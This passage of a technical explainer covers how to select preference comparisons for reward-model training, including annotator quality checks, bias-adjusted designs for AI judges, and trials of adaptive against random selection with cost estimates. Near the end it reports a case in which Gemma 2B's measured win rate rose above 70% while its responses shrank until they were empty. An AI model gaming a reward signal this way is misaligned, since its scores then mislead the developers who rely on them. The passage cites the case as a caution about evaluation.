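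To use CUSUM on annotators, the developer has to decide what counts as a positive residual. The residual could be positive when the annotator chooses the favourite, the longer response or the one shown first. The first option is best for detecting carelessness, but it only works if some comparisons have a clear favourite.

### Reserving clear comparisons as checks

The developer should therefore set aside some clear-cut comparisons for every annotator, even though the selection rule may rank them low. Suppose each annotator judges 20 comparisons in which the favourite has a 95% chance, and the developer looks into anyone who picks the underdog four or more times:

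| Annotator | Expected underdog choices | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1 | 1.6% |
| Clicks at random half the time | 5.5 | 84% |
| Clicks at random every time | 10 | 99.9% |

These checks are useful as training data too. A comparison with a 95% favourite provides 19% as much information about β as an even one with the same feature difference. The random comparisons that the developer already collects will also include some with a clear favourite.

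The favourite is the reward model's prediction and may be wrong, so several annotators should judge each check. If one person picks the underdog and nine pick the favourite, the developer should investigate that one annotator. If eight of the ten pick the underdog, the reward model is probably making a confident mistake of the kind that uncertainty sampling misses. It makes sense to look for such mistakes before judging the annotators, because *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* reports that false alarms can become much more common at particular ability levels when the response model is wrong.

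### How adaptive comparative judgement checks its judges

ACJ programs routinely calculate misfit for judges and pieces of work. In the geography study by Whitehouse and Pollitt, 61 of 3,519 judgements (1.7%) had an absolute standardized residual above 2. They note that this was in line with earlier comparisons between exam boards, where the share was usually below 5%. But as the table of residuals shows, an upset produces a residual above 2 only if the favourite had more than an 80% chance of winning. A program that pairs similar essays creates few such comparisons, so a low share isn't strong evidence of careful judging.

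For each judge, Whitehouse and Pollitt also calculated a weighted mean square:

weighted mean square = Σ(y − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

A judge's infit mean square should be about 1 if the judge behaves as the model predicts, and higher if the judge disagrees with the others. One study left out the other common misfit statistics because adaptive pairing makes them erratic. Infit is steadier because it gives less weight to comparisons between items of very different quality, but comparisons between closely matched items pull it towards 1 for every judge, including careless ones.

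The average across the 23 judges was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Whitehouse and Pollitt find a value below 1 unsurprising because the process is meant to produce agreement. Much of the shortfall may come from estimation. The program fitted 564 essay scores to 3,519 judgements, which would lower the average to about 0.84 even if every judge followed the model exactly.

One judge's misfit was more than two standard deviations above the average, and three more were over one standard deviation above it. A normal distribution would put about 0.5 of 23 judges past the higher threshold and 3.7 past the lower one, so these counts alone are weak evidence of a problem. The patterns among the judges are better evidence. Those who taught only younger pupils had an average misfit of 1.19, compared with 0.67 for those who taught only at the level of the essays. Judges with higher misfit also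 tended to be slower, with a correlation of 0.60 between misfit and median judging time. This rose to 0.79 without one experienced examiner who had used the exercise to critique the assessment objectives. People who click carelessly are usually fast, so Whitehouse and Pollitt's interpretation that these judges were applying different criteria is more plausible.

They applied the same statistic to the essays and found 20 that divided the judges. They suggest sending such essays to a few senior judges with a record of consistency, and a developer can do the same with divisive comparisons. That only makes sense if there is a shared standard for the senior judges to apply.

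### Where the Bradley-Terry model fails

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding features doesn't help, because a cycle would still require A's score to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. But noise also produces cycles. If three responses have equal scores, 2 of the 8 equally likely outcomes are cycles (25%). If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts cycles 13% of the time. To test for real cycles, the developer can collect all three comparisons for each of, say, 1,000 sets of three responses and compare the share of cycles with the model's prediction. If the prediction is 13%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

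A stricter test uses repeated judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the model is wrong, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle.

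Position effects are simpler to find. The developer shows the responses in random order and counts how often annotators pick the one shown first. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so a rate of 53% would be hard to explain by chance. Adding a constant to the model then estimates the size of the effect:

P(first response preferred) = σ(x·β + c)

The basic model also doesn't allow for ties. If annotators have to choose, their choices between equally good responses are noise. A common extension gives "A better", "B better" and "tie" probabilities proportional to exp(r(A)), exp(r(B)) and ν·exp((r(A) + r(B))/2), where ν controls how common ties are. With ν = 1, the tie rate falls from 33% for equal scores to 12% for scores 4 apart. The developer can offer a tie option on part of a batch and check for this decline. If ties are just as common when the model predicts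 a clear winner as when it predicts a close call, annotators may lack the knowledge to judge, or the model may leave out something they see.

When groups of annotators disagree, their combined judgments can look like a tie. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, and each person picks their favourite 95% of the time. A wins 59% of the comparisons, so the model treats the responses as nearly equal and an adaptive program may keep selecting similar pairs. Asking the same people again can distinguish this from a true tie, because they would repeat their choice 90% of the time rather than about half the time. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covers many different pairs, which could include both true ties and pairs that divide annotators.

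Disagreement between annotators can create cycles in the pooled data even when each annotator is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The developer should therefore look for cycles within each annotator's choices as well as in the pooled data.

If the groups are known in advance, the developer can add a separate set of weights for each group and check whether the model predicts held-out choices better. This is more reliable than testing comparisons one by one, because a 5% significance test would flag about 50 of 1,000 comparisons even if the two groups fully agreed on all of them. The groups should judge the same comparisons, or at least random samples from the same set, because otherwise differences between topics could be mistaken for disagreement between the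 groups.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

The consistency multiplier described earlier, γⱼ for annotator j, lets a reward model allow for differences in reliability:

P(annotator j prefers A to B) = σ(γⱼ(r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator with a multiplier of 0 chooses at random. One with a strongly negative multiplier consistently picks the lower-scoring response, perhaps because they mixed up the buttons. The developer has to set the average multiplier, usually to 1, because doubling every multiplier and halving every score would not change the predictions.

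If annotator j picks the favourite 73% of the time when the score gap is 2, the multiplier is log(0.73/0.27)/2, or about 0.5. Someone with a multiplier of 1 would pick it 88% of the time. The information that one comparison provides about a multiplier is g²P(1 − P), where g is the score gap. For someone whose multiplier is 1:

| Score gap | Favourite's chance | Information about the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
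| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |

A comparison between evenly matched items again provides no information about the multiplier. The best checks are comparisons in which the favourite has about a 92% chance of being chosen, and around 25 of them are enough to estimate the multiplier with a standard error of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues describe a method for selecting comparisons and annotators jointly, which relies on these estimates. The program chooses the assignment that adds the most information about β within the quotas, then updates the scores and multipliers once the answers arrive.

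An unlucky start can permanently lower an attentive annotator's estimated multiplier. In ten checks where the favourite has a 90% chance of being picked, an attentive annotator has a 7% chance of picking the underdog at least three times. With exactly three, the estimated multiplier is 0.39. If the program then stops giving that person work, no new judgments can correct the estimate. A prior that pulls multipliers towards 1 helps, as does guaranteeing everyone a minimum number of randomly assigned comparisons.

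A low multiplier may also reflect a minority view. Suppose most annotators prefer brief answers to every question, but one prefers brief answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, and follows this preference 95% of the time. If the batch contains equal numbers of each kind of question, this annotator picks the brief answer in 95% of factual comparisons and 5% of personal ones, or 50% overall. If the score gaps are also similar throughout, the estimated multiplier is about 0, the same as for someone choosing at random, so the model gives almost no weight to this annotator's judgments even though they are as consistent as anyone else's.

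Repeating a few comparisons distinguishes the two, because this annotator makes the same choice about 90% of the time and the coin-tosser only half the time. The developer can also check where the disagreements occur, since carelessness should affect all topics about equally, while a different view shows up in particular ones. A separate weight for long answers to personal questions would fit this annotator much better than a low multiplier.

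The right response to a misfitting annotator depends on what the developer wants from the judgements. For a high-stakes exam, Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest giving the judge feedback and letting them continue, giving feedback and removing them from the session, or deleting their decisions and having others repeat the work. All three are reasonable when annotators are supposed to apply the developer's standard. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, removing people for disagreeing makes the group less representative, and only evidence of carelessness, such as inconsistent answers to a repeated comparison, justifies removing someone.

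### Choosing comparisons for a biased AI judge

Many developers supplement human annotators with AI judges, which are cheap but can have systematic biases. To guard against these biases, developers usually calibrate the judge against human choices on a reference set. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this calibration can fail once a program chooses the comparisons, because errors that cancelled out in the reference set may no longer do so.

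Their simplest example has a single feature. People are indifferent in every comparison, but the judge picks the response shown first 60% of the time, an error of 0.1. The push on the feature's weight is the average of this error times x, the first response's lead on the feature:

| Lead, x | Share of reference set | Push | Share after selection | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | +0.030 | 33% | +0.100 |
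| 2 | 20% | +0.040 | 33% | +0.067 |
| −1 | 70% | −0.070 | 33% | −0.033 |
| Total | | 0 | | +0.133 |

In the reference set, the judge's bias doesn't affect the weight. After selection, a reward model trained on the judge's answers would give a response with a lead of 3 about a 59% chance of winning, although people don't care about the feature.

Du and colleagues therefore estimate the bias together with the reward. They model the judge's choices as

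P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(x·β + w·a)

where w describes features that may bias the judge and a is the size of their effects. Human choices follow the same formula without w·a. The information that remains about human preferences is then

I = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

Here A is the apparent information about β, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much they overlap. If a change in β and a change in the bias would affect the judge's answers in the same way, those answers can't show which one is responsible, and the subtraction removes that part of the information.

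With a constant bias towards the first response, the judge's remaining information is just P(1 − P) times the variance of x. In the example, that leads to very different choices, assuming that each type of comparison must make up at least 5% of the total:

| Selection rule | Shares with x = 3, 2 and −1 | Apparent information | Information left | Predicted policy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bias | 90%, 5%, 5% | 2.00 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
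| Equal shares | 33% each | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Adjusts for the bias | 46%, 5%, 49% | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

Policy risk is the expected harm to the policy, scaled by the number of judge labels, when the developer has as many human labels as judge labels. The rule that ignores the bias does worse than equal shares. It takes almost all its comparisons from the type with a lead of 3, so the model can hardly separate the judge's preference for the feature from its preference for the first position. Over 6,000 simulated repetitions per setting, the measured risks came close to these predictions.

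Randomizing the order of the responses would solve this problem, because it makes the average x zero. It wouldn't help with a judge that overrates long or confident responses, since that bias doesn't depend on the order.

The full method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), also gives more weight to errors in β that would change the trained policy more. Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between language models' responses, using archived answers from 17 AI judges. They tried 15 budgets, which combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256, 512 or 1,024 judge labels, and repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data. They measured regret, which is how far the policy implied by the estimated reward departs from one based on a reference reward model fitted to separate human judgements:

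| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Policy-weighted, without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matching rule without the bias adjustment, and it was lower in 14 of the 15 splits. NAOD's regret was also 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal selection. Uncertainty sampling did worse than collecting no new labels.

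Adjusting for bias improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points over the unadjusted rule. Du and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so it can miss improvements in the probabilities. That is fair, but regret is also an indirect measure. They calculated it from the formula for the best policy instead of training a language model, and for each judge the estimated and reference rewards used the same two features. The results show that adjusting for bias brings the estimated reward closer to the human reference, but they don't yet show that it produces a better language model.

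The benefit also depended on the budget and the judge. NAOD beat the unadjusted rule on average at all 15 budgets, but its lead shrank as the number of judge labels increased. At the two budgets with the most judge labels and at least 256 human labels, D-optimal selection was slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The gains were largest for judges whose bias was hardest to separate from human preferences, such as the base version of Llama 3 8B, and there was essentially no gain for the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. All 17 judges were older open models, so the gains may be smaller with today's stronger judges.

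The method needs a good model of the judge's bias, which takes data to learn. In the Arena tests, the researchers used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels for this and didn't count them towards the budgets. They then varied the amount of earlier data in a simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 new human ones:

| Earlier human–judge pairs | Difference in policy risk from adjusting for bias |
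|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

With 240 or 480 earlier pairs, the adjustment made the policy worse, because the program based its choice of comparisons on a poor estimate of the bias. The two rules performed equally well with 960 pairs, and the adjustment clearly helped with 1,920.

The bias model's flexibility also matters. In another simulation, the policy risk was 0.70 with the correct model and 27.6 when the model left out the bias. Adding one unnecessary bias feature raised the risk only to 0.76. But a bias model flexible enough to explain any answer from the judge raised it to 4.0, because the judge's labels then provided no information about human preferences. A developer with few paired labels should therefore start with a small bias model, perhaps covering position and length, and use D-optimal selection until there are enough pairs to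 estimate the bias well.

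## Testing whether adaptive selection is worth its cost

Adaptive selection takes more work than random selection because the developer has to build the selection program and retrain the reward model between batches. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many comparisons adaptive selection saves, and that number depends on the baseline the developer uses.

### Adaptive tests against good fixed tests

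Lin and colleagues summarize a series of simulations in which adaptive pairwise personality tests typically matched the accuracy of non-adaptive ones at about half the length. The series includes *Computerized Adaptive Testing with the Zinnes and Griggs Pairwise Preference Ideal Point* (Stark and Chernyshenko, 2011), which compared adaptive and non-adaptive tests of 10, 20 and 40 items, and simulations by Stark and colleagues that found gains similar to those of ordinary adaptive tests of a single trait.

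But such studies usually compare adaptive selection with random selection under some content constraints, and real tests rarely choose items at random. Without an adaptive test, a programme would normally give everyone the same set of its best items. Lin and colleagues therefore compared adaptive tests with fixed tests that they had also optimized.

The researchers recruited 1,440 people through a website for practising job assessments and randomly assigned each person to one of four tests. Each person saw 120 pairs of adjectives and chose the one in each pair that described them better. The adjectives came from a bank of 279 and measured six personality traits. In the two adaptive tests, the program chose each pair by A-optimality, using the person's current trait estimates. In the two fixed tests, it used the same rule but assumed a person who was average on all six traits.

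One test of each type matched the adjectives strictly for social desirability, and the other leniently. Matching makes it harder for people to choose whichever adjective sounds better. The researchers used the adjectives' average ratings on a six-point scale as a stand-in for desirability, and allowed a difference of 0.5 under strict matching and 1.0 under lenient matching.

After removing repeat entries, people with weak English and those who answered suspiciously, they analysed 1,150 people. The average standard errors were:

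| Trait | Adaptive, lenient | Fixed, lenient | Adaptive, strict | Fixed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| Emotionality | 0.502 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.524 |
| Extraversion | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.423 | 0.431 |
| Agreeableness | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.408 | 0.411 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.449 | 0.447 |
| Openness | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.619 |

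The gains from adaptation were tiny. With lenient matching, the fixed test would need only five more pairs (about 4%) to match the adaptive test on an average trait, assuming extra pairs would be as informative as the existing ones. By comparison, when an adaptive test works at half the length, the fixed test needs 100% more pairs. The 4% estimate relies on standard errors from the statistical model, which can be overconfident about adaptive tests, but a matching simulation with known true scores showed a similar pattern.

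Adaptive selection had no notable advantage in shorter tests, probably because the early trait estimates were too unreliable to guide the choice of pairs. It helped more for people whose traits were far from average, since the fixed test suited them least.

Besides the tougher baseline, Lin and colleagues blame their small item bank, which left few items to choose from by the end. The adjectives also discriminated weakly, so selecting them carefully gained little.

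A developer can avoid the small-bank problem by generating more responses, but the tougher baseline still applies to reward models. The equivalent of the fixed test is a batch chosen all at once by D-optimality, using the weights from an earlier round or setting them all to zero. This batch may be hard to beat, because adaptive tests improve most on fixed ones when measuring people who differ from the average, whereas a developer usually estimates one set of weights, β, for everybody. If the earlier weights are roughly right, a fixed batch chosen with them is already close to optimal.

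### Recent comparisons with random selection

Adaptive selection of preference data has had mixed results since at least 2017, when researchers chose comparisons on which several reward models disagreed and found that this hurt performance on some tasks. Models and training methods have changed a great deal since then, so studies from 2025 and 2026 are a better guide.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between simulated and human labels. Zhou and Biyik trained reward models for 12 simulated robot-control tasks with a budget of 60 comparisons, after a starting set of eight. They tested five ways of estimating the reward model's uncertainty and chose comparisons by expected information gain, the same criterion as BALD. With labels from a simulated annotator, adaptive selection significantly beat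 random selection for three of the five methods. With labels from crowd workers, it didn't beat random selection for any of them.

The crowd workers may have differed in their preferences, and none of the methods predicted their choices well. The result therefore doesn't show whether carelessness, disagreement or something else removed the advantage.

Even with simulated labels, the choice of reward model often mattered more than the choice of comparisons. Across the five methods, the effect of adaptive selection on the researchers' measure of learning speed ranged from worsening it by 0.02 to improving it by 0.12. Switching from the weakest method to the researchers' own improved the measure by 0.25. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed similarly regardless of method or selection rule.

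Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive selection for DPO. Their program first picked the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. They used sets of 10,000 examples about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models and the GPT-5 family.

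Adaptive selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection and sometimes did clearly worse. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, a small Qwen model trained on randomly chosen pairs beat its starting version 85% of the time, compared with 66% when trained on adaptively chosen pairs. Adaptive selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training instead of 9.

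With a weak reward model as the judge, Gemma 2B lost an average of 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks under random selection, but only 0.4 points under adaptive selection. The benefit was much less clear for stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one adaptive rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out gains from other rules or in larger models.

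*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports much larger gains. The researchers collected responses from 30 language models and had an AI judge label one pair per prompt. They then used the labels both to train a language model by DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

| Selection rule | What it tends to pair | Language model | Reward model |
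|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two strong responses | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A strong response and a weak one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
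| DeltaQwen (fixed) | A large model's response and a small model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, all three older adaptive rules did worse than random selection for the language model, and two did worse for the reward model. The two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, beat random selection for both models. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in pairs was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 adaptively chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset without adaptive selection.

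Whether adaptive selection looks worthwhile again depends on the baseline. DeltaQwen, in the last row, always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small one and assumes the large model's response is better, so it needs no labels. It slightly outperformed both new adaptive rules for the language model, mainly because of one benchmark. But it was far worse than random selection for the reward model, and did much worse with two other training algorithms. A developer who used only DPO on common topics might not need adaptive selection.

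Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large predicted difference but found little benefit. The response pools may explain this, because responses from 30 models of very different sizes differ much more in quality than responses from a single model.

*ActiveDPO* offers two other reasons for the mixed results. Selection methods tend to perform alike when the labels are very noisy, and they differ less for larger models. The most useful data also depended on which language model the researchers trained, so a gain with one model may not carry over to another.

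Some studies have found gains with human labels. Zhao and Jun's two-part criterion improved predictions of held-out human choices, and Bergström and colleagues' rule matched or beat the alternatives on three sets of human judgements. The best method may also depend on the annotation budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that an adaptive pairing scheme produced better annotations when the budget was small, while a different method worked best when annotation was almost unlimited.

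### Why simulated labels can flatter adaptive selection

Simulations are inexpensive and let researchers repeat an experiment many times. But simulated annotators, such as the reward models that supplied the labels for Shen and colleagues, usually fit the statistical model that the selection program assumes, and fatigue doesn't affect them.

This tends to favour adaptive selection because human labels are often worst on the comparisons that adaptive programs seek out. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) observes that highly uncertain data points typically have noisier labels. Suppose an annotator clicks at random, without reading, in a share q of comparisons. The chance of choosing the favourite becomes P′ = (1 − q)P + q/2, and for a feature difference of 1 the information falls to

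I = ((1 − q)P(1 − P))² / (P′(1 − P′))

Suppose q is 40% when the responses seem equally good, but only 5% when one has an 80% chance of being preferred:

| Favourite's chance, P | Information from a simulated annotator | Information with random clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The even comparison is more than 50% more informative than the clearer one in the simulation, but about a third less informative with this human annotator.

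Adding random mistakes to the simulation doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and Biyik's simulated annotator gave roughly 5% to 15% wrong labels, and adaptive selection still often won. Human mistakes also tend to cluster. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026), ten people sorted 3,000 news articles into four categories and were right 74% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of articles that all ten got wrong would have been well below one. The actual number was 89, although some of these may reflect errors in the answer key.

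Totakura and colleagues then tested eight selection methods on the human labels for the news articles and two other sets of texts. No method was consistently best. On the news articles, even the three most accurate methods didn't beat random selection by a statistically significant margin. Methods that collected labels from several people for the same text tended to do better than those designed to find the single best annotator.

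Preferences are even harder to simulate because there may be no right answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that even research that allows for annotators' mistakes often assumes a single correct label. A simulation is still useful for finding bugs and rejecting rules that fail under ideal conditions, but the developer needs human labels to estimate how many comparisons a rule will save.

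### Replaying labels the developer already has

The cheapest trial with human labels uses comparisons that people have already judged. The developer hides the labels, lets each selection method choose comparisons, and reveals the labels only for those it chooses. The existing comparisons should be a random sample, because a pool chosen by an earlier adaptive method would already reflect that method's choices.

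The trial should include three methods:

- **Random selection**, with the same topic quotas and limits on reuse as the other methods.
- **Optimized fixed selection**, which picks the whole set by D-optimality before seeing any of the hidden labels.
- **Adaptive selection**, which updates the reward model after each batch.

The developer should start all three methods from the same model, use the same training procedure, and tune each method equally carefully, since a well-tuned adaptive method can easily beat a poorly tuned baseline. The developer should also evaluate all three on the same random test set, made up of prompts that none of the methods can select.

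The pool needs to be much larger than the budget. If each method takes 10,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000, about half the random selection will also be in the adaptive selection, which hides much of the difference between them. With a budget of 2,000, the overlap is only about 10%.

A replay can also underestimate adaptive selection. Many datasets contain only one judged pair per prompt, whereas a live program could choose from all 45 pairs among ten responses. Filling in the missing labels with a model brings back the problems of simulation. In one test that *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* describes as semi-synthetic, people had supplied only 9.6% of the possible labels, so a model generated most of the labels that the program requested.

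The adaptive and random methods should get equal budgets of money or time, not equal numbers of comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per comparison. If adaptively chosen comparisons take 75 seconds on average and random ones take 60, the adaptive method should get 1,600 comparisons for every 2,000 random ones.

The developer should repeat the trial with at least ten random starts, because results can vary widely between runs. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, adaptive selection averaged a 76% win rate and random selection 55%. But each average came from only three runs, which varied so much that the standard error of the difference was about 16 percentage points.

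The developer should also measure accuracy at several budgets. If the adaptive method reaches 72% accuracy with 2,000 comparisons and random selection needs 2,600, adaptation saves 23% of the labels. This saving is easier to weigh against costs than a small difference in accuracy. The developer should also calculate the saving against the fixed method, because some of the advantage over random selection may come from choosing varied comparisons, which doesn't require adaptation. The trial should leave room for accuracy to improve. Totakura and colleagues saw almost no change on the news articles when they started with 500 correct labels, but accuracy rose steadily when they started with 50 or 100.

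An average can hide losses on important topics, so the developer should report accuracy for each topic. With ten topics and a 5% significance test for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The developer should therefore check any surprising loss on new data before acting on it.

### Checking the trained model and the annotators

A better reward model may not produce a better language model, so the trial should end by training the language model that the developer plans to release, or a smaller version of it. The developer should then have people or a separate judge evaluate the results, and also run ordinary tests of ability. A single score isn't enough. Oh and colleagues report that during training with one reward model, Gemma 2B's measured win rate rose above 70% even though its responses got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty.

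A replay can't show how annotators would react to a steady supply of close comparisons. If the replay looks promising, the developer can run a small live trial that mixes comparisons from all three methods in each annotator's queue, without revealing which is which. The developer can then compare the methods on how long annotators take, how often they skip and how often they make the same choice when shown the same comparison a few days later.

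People may not notice much difference between adaptive and fixed tests. In Lin and colleagues' study, both groups gave similar answers about how often the two adjectives in a pair seemed equally like them. But the fixed tests also used carefully chosen pairs, so this doesn't show that adaptive comparisons feel as easy as random ones.

### Counting the costs

The value of adaptation is the number of labels it saves multiplied by the price of a label, minus the extra costs:

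net saving = (labels saved × cost per label) − engineering − computing − cost of delay

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a label at $0.10 to $0.70. A specialist's judgement could cost far more, perhaps $20. If engineering, computing and delay add $20,000, the project would break even if random selection would have needed this many labels:

| Cost per label | If adaptation saves 25% | If adaptation saves 10% |
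|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| $0.70 | 114,000 | 286,000 |
| $20 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Adaptive selection is therefore much easier to justify for specialist annotation than for ordinary crowd work. A team can also spread the cost of building the program over several projects, though someone has to maintain it and check that it still works with each new model.

Generating responses can be a large part of the computing cost. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reduces the number of labels needed by generating 30 responses per prompt and using only two. The extra generation is worthwhile when labels are expensive, but not when an AI judge can label a pair for less than the extra responses cost.

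Delay matters most when annotators have to wait for the model to retrain. The developer can avoid this wait by choosing the next batch before the current one is finished, but the program then uses slightly older estimates. Larger batches also reduce waiting, but they give the program fewer chances to adapt. The trial should use the batch size and delays that the team expects in practice.

### When to drop adaptation

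The team should decide before the trial how large a saving would justify the cost. Otherwise, it's easy to keep adjusting the adaptive method until it wins. The following results would be good reasons to drop it:

- The fixed method does as well at the planned budget, within the margin of error. The team should then use the fixed method.
- Adaptation wins with simulated labels but not with human ones.
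- The advantage disappears after accounting for slower or less consistent annotators.
- Accuracy falls on a high-stakes topic, and stricter quotas don't fix it.
- The reward model improves, but the language model trained with it doesn't.
- The labels saved are worth less than the engineering, computing and delay.

If the trial is inconclusive, the team should use random selection because it is simpler to run and check. Its labels will also still be useful as a fair sample when the team changes its reward model. The team could spend the money it saves on more comparisons or on second opinions about difficult ones. It can repeat the trial if labels become more expensive or a much better selection method appears.
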